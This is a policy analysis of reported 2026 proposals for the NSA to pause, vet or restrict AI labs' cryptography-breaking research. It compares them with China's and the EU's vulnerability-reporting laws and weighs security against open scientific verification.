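Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. Clearances are common for private employees who do secret government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

According to the same sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography research. Google's had almost stopped in November. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, yet the company published its lattice papers on November 30, so its pause either applied only to new work or excluded some subjects.

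Accounts differ on whether the labs had a choice. Reuters writes that they paused at the NSA's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration "asked" them to pause, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley uses both "request" and "order", and places the order in the week of the public warning, which does not fit a pause that began in October. Soghoian writes that the NSA "imposed" the shutdown. *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (Democracy Now!, 2026) says the agency "directed" the companies to limit their work, and that its legal authority to do so is unclear. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

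The reports based on inside sources mostly describe a request, and the stronger words come largely from commentary on those reports. But the difference may matter less than it seems, because a company that needs an agency's goodwill to launch its next product will find it hard to refuse its requests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The NSA's denial may also depend on the exact meaning of "pause".

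If the government wanted to compel the labs, its older legal tools would be poorly suited to the task. Secrecy orders require a patent application. The rules on classified information cover only what the government owns, produces or controls, and that normally excludes a discovery by an employee of a private company. Export controls can restrict sharing technology with foreigners, but they exempt information that a company publishes. Congress could pass a new law, but it would have to survive the free-speech arguments made about cryptography in 1978 and the 1990s. A contract avoids most of these problems, because a company can agree to conditions that the government could not impose on it.

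### The case for controls

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei. By his account, the labs told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office within NIST, that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, each further month of research may give a thief more to take. It may not help defenders much, because once operators are replacing an algorithm as fast as they can, a better attack on it mainly adds danger.

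A government also knows things that a lab doesn't, such as how close a foreign intelligence service is to the same result and which weapons depend on the algorithm. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. A lab, meanwhile, can gain customers and prestige from a famous result, so it is poorly placed to decide alone when to announce one. A careless announcement can do damage even without an attack. Wheatley reports that bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value after the December disclosures, which contained no method.

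Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, was among those that paused, has accepted much of this argument. According to Geo News, he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how labs do such sensitive work and "who sees what when". His support is somewhat more credible because OpenAI gives up valuable research by agreeing, though he also has an interest in good relations with Washington.

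These arguments justify some of the proposals better than others. The risk of theft is a reason to demand better security at the labs, whoever works there. The government also knows things the labs don't, which is a reason for labs to consult it before they publish. Neither argument makes it necessary for every researcher to hold a clearance, and the risk of theft justifies a pause only until the labs have secured their systems.

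### Would foreign rivals catch up?

Goldwasser opposes slowing the research but welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers. Her position is compatible with a duty to report but not with an open-ended pause. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the NSA's plan to fail because foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not.

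One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Taken literally, this would cut the American lead to about a month. That probably overstates the loss, because the labs kept improving their models' general abilities and can return to cryptography with better tools than they had in October. But if Chinese models are 90 days behind, even a pause that worked perfectly until they caught up would cover only a small part of a three-year migration.

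The objection is therefore much stronger against permanent rules than against a pause of a few weeks while a lab improves its security. A pause also does more harm if it covers the algorithms now being adopted, because operators need to hear about any weakness in ML-KEM or ML-DSA before they buy equipment that depends on those algorithms. A rule could pause attacks on RSA and elliptic curves, which are being phased out, and still allow tests of their successors.

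### Who would check the results?

A system's security depends on people who don't work for its designer, even when the designer is a government. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip to which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Castro, who recounts this episode, argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry heavyweights and independent experts have made a similar case.

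Clearances would exclude many of the best researchers. The United States normally grants them only to its own citizens, and the investigation can take months. Two Belgians designed AES, and most of ML-KEM's designers worked in Europe. Under a strict clearance rule, Anthropic might have had to keep the HAWK attack from the scheme's own designers, including Leo Ducas in the Netherlands. According to Democracy Now!, academics would also lose access to AI tools for encryption research, leaving the work to the NSA and the researchers it approves.

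Supporters of the rules could answer that exceptions would solve most of this. A rule could exempt algorithms that nobody uses yet, and the NSA could give security clearances to a small group of outside cryptographers to work on the rest. Such a group would be better than none, but its members could not publish their reasoning, so other specialists would have to accept their conclusions on trust. People with clearances often have to submit later writing on the subject for official review, which an academic may not want to do for the rest of a career.

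If a lab only has to show the NSA its results first, it can still warn the public when the agency stays silent too long. But if everyone at the lab who understands the result has also signed a secrecy agreement with the government, nobody may be free to give the warning, and the NSA could keep the discovery for its own use, as it kept EternalBlue. A requirement to show the NSA first is much safer for the public if it comes with a time limit. The equities process already gives agencies 12 business days to object and negotiate, so a government could reasonably have about as long to give a lab its first answer.

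### Allies and foreign users

Most people who depend on these algorithms live outside the United States. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Something similar happened in January 1987, when the US Patent Office put a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues had developed in Israel and already lectured on abroad. The office withdrew the order within days, and the NSA apparently helped, because its own mathematicians saw that the order made no sense.

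American labs also employ foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to colleagues with US passports. Some might take their skills to a lab abroad, which would undermine a measure meant to keep knowledge from spreading.

The NSA can reply that it shares findings with allies, as it did when it briefed the UK centre before the December warning, but those two agencies are unusually close. A German hospital or an Indian bank uses the same cryptography, and its government may be both a partner and a target of American intelligence, which gives the NSA less reason to brief that government quickly. A lab with customers in such countries should therefore ask, when it reports a finding, which other countries the US government intends to tell and by what date.

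### Reporting duties in China and Europe

China already requires companies to tell its government about software flaws early. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that reports reach bodies with ties to China's foreign intelligence service. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the Log4j flaw to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

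Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Once a manufacturer learns of the exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice, both to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft because governments could misuse a collection of unfixed flaws or lose it to hackers. The final law lets the national team delay passing on a report for security reasons.

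| Rule | Who must report | When the duty begins | Would it cover an attack on an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | Makers of network products | A maker learns of a flaw in its product | Perhaps, if the lab's own products use the algorithm |
| EU, 2026 | Manufacturers | Attackers are exploiting the flaw | Only after someone has used the attack |
| NSA proposal | AI companies | A lab has a significant code-breaking result | Yes |

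The Chinese and European rules apply to products, and an algorithm isn't a product. A lab that finds a weakness in a standard signature scheme also didn't make the scheme. China's ministry could argue that the weakness is a flaw in every product that uses the scheme, including the lab's own, and a Chinese lab would probably not want to test that argument in court. In Europe the lab would have no duty until an attack took place, though the law lets anyone report a flaw in a product voluntarily. After an attack, thousands of manufacturers might have to report the same weakness within 24 hours, although none of them could fix it.

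A duty to report mathematical findings would need a clearer trigger than the word "significant" in the NSA's proposal. A law could require a report when an attack lowers the security level of an approved algorithm by more than, say, ten bits at a key size that standards still recommend. The attack on seven-round AES would not count, because it does not weaken the full cipher, and neither would the HAWK attack, because nobody had approved HAWK. Labs could keep publishing such results as they do now.

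A 48-hour deadline would also be too short for these findings, since people needed nearly a month to check the AES attack. The lab could send a short notice within days, mark it as unconfirmed, and report again when the check is complete. In the United States, the notice should go to NIST as well as the NSA, so that an agency with no interest in using the weakness knows about it from the start.

Any government that demands to see attacks first should expect other governments to demand the same. A lab with customers in 30 countries might then have to describe each attack to 30 governments, many of which run intelligence services that would like to use it. The US government would be unlikely to want American labs to accept that. This is a reason for it to ask those labs for no more than it would let other countries ask of them.
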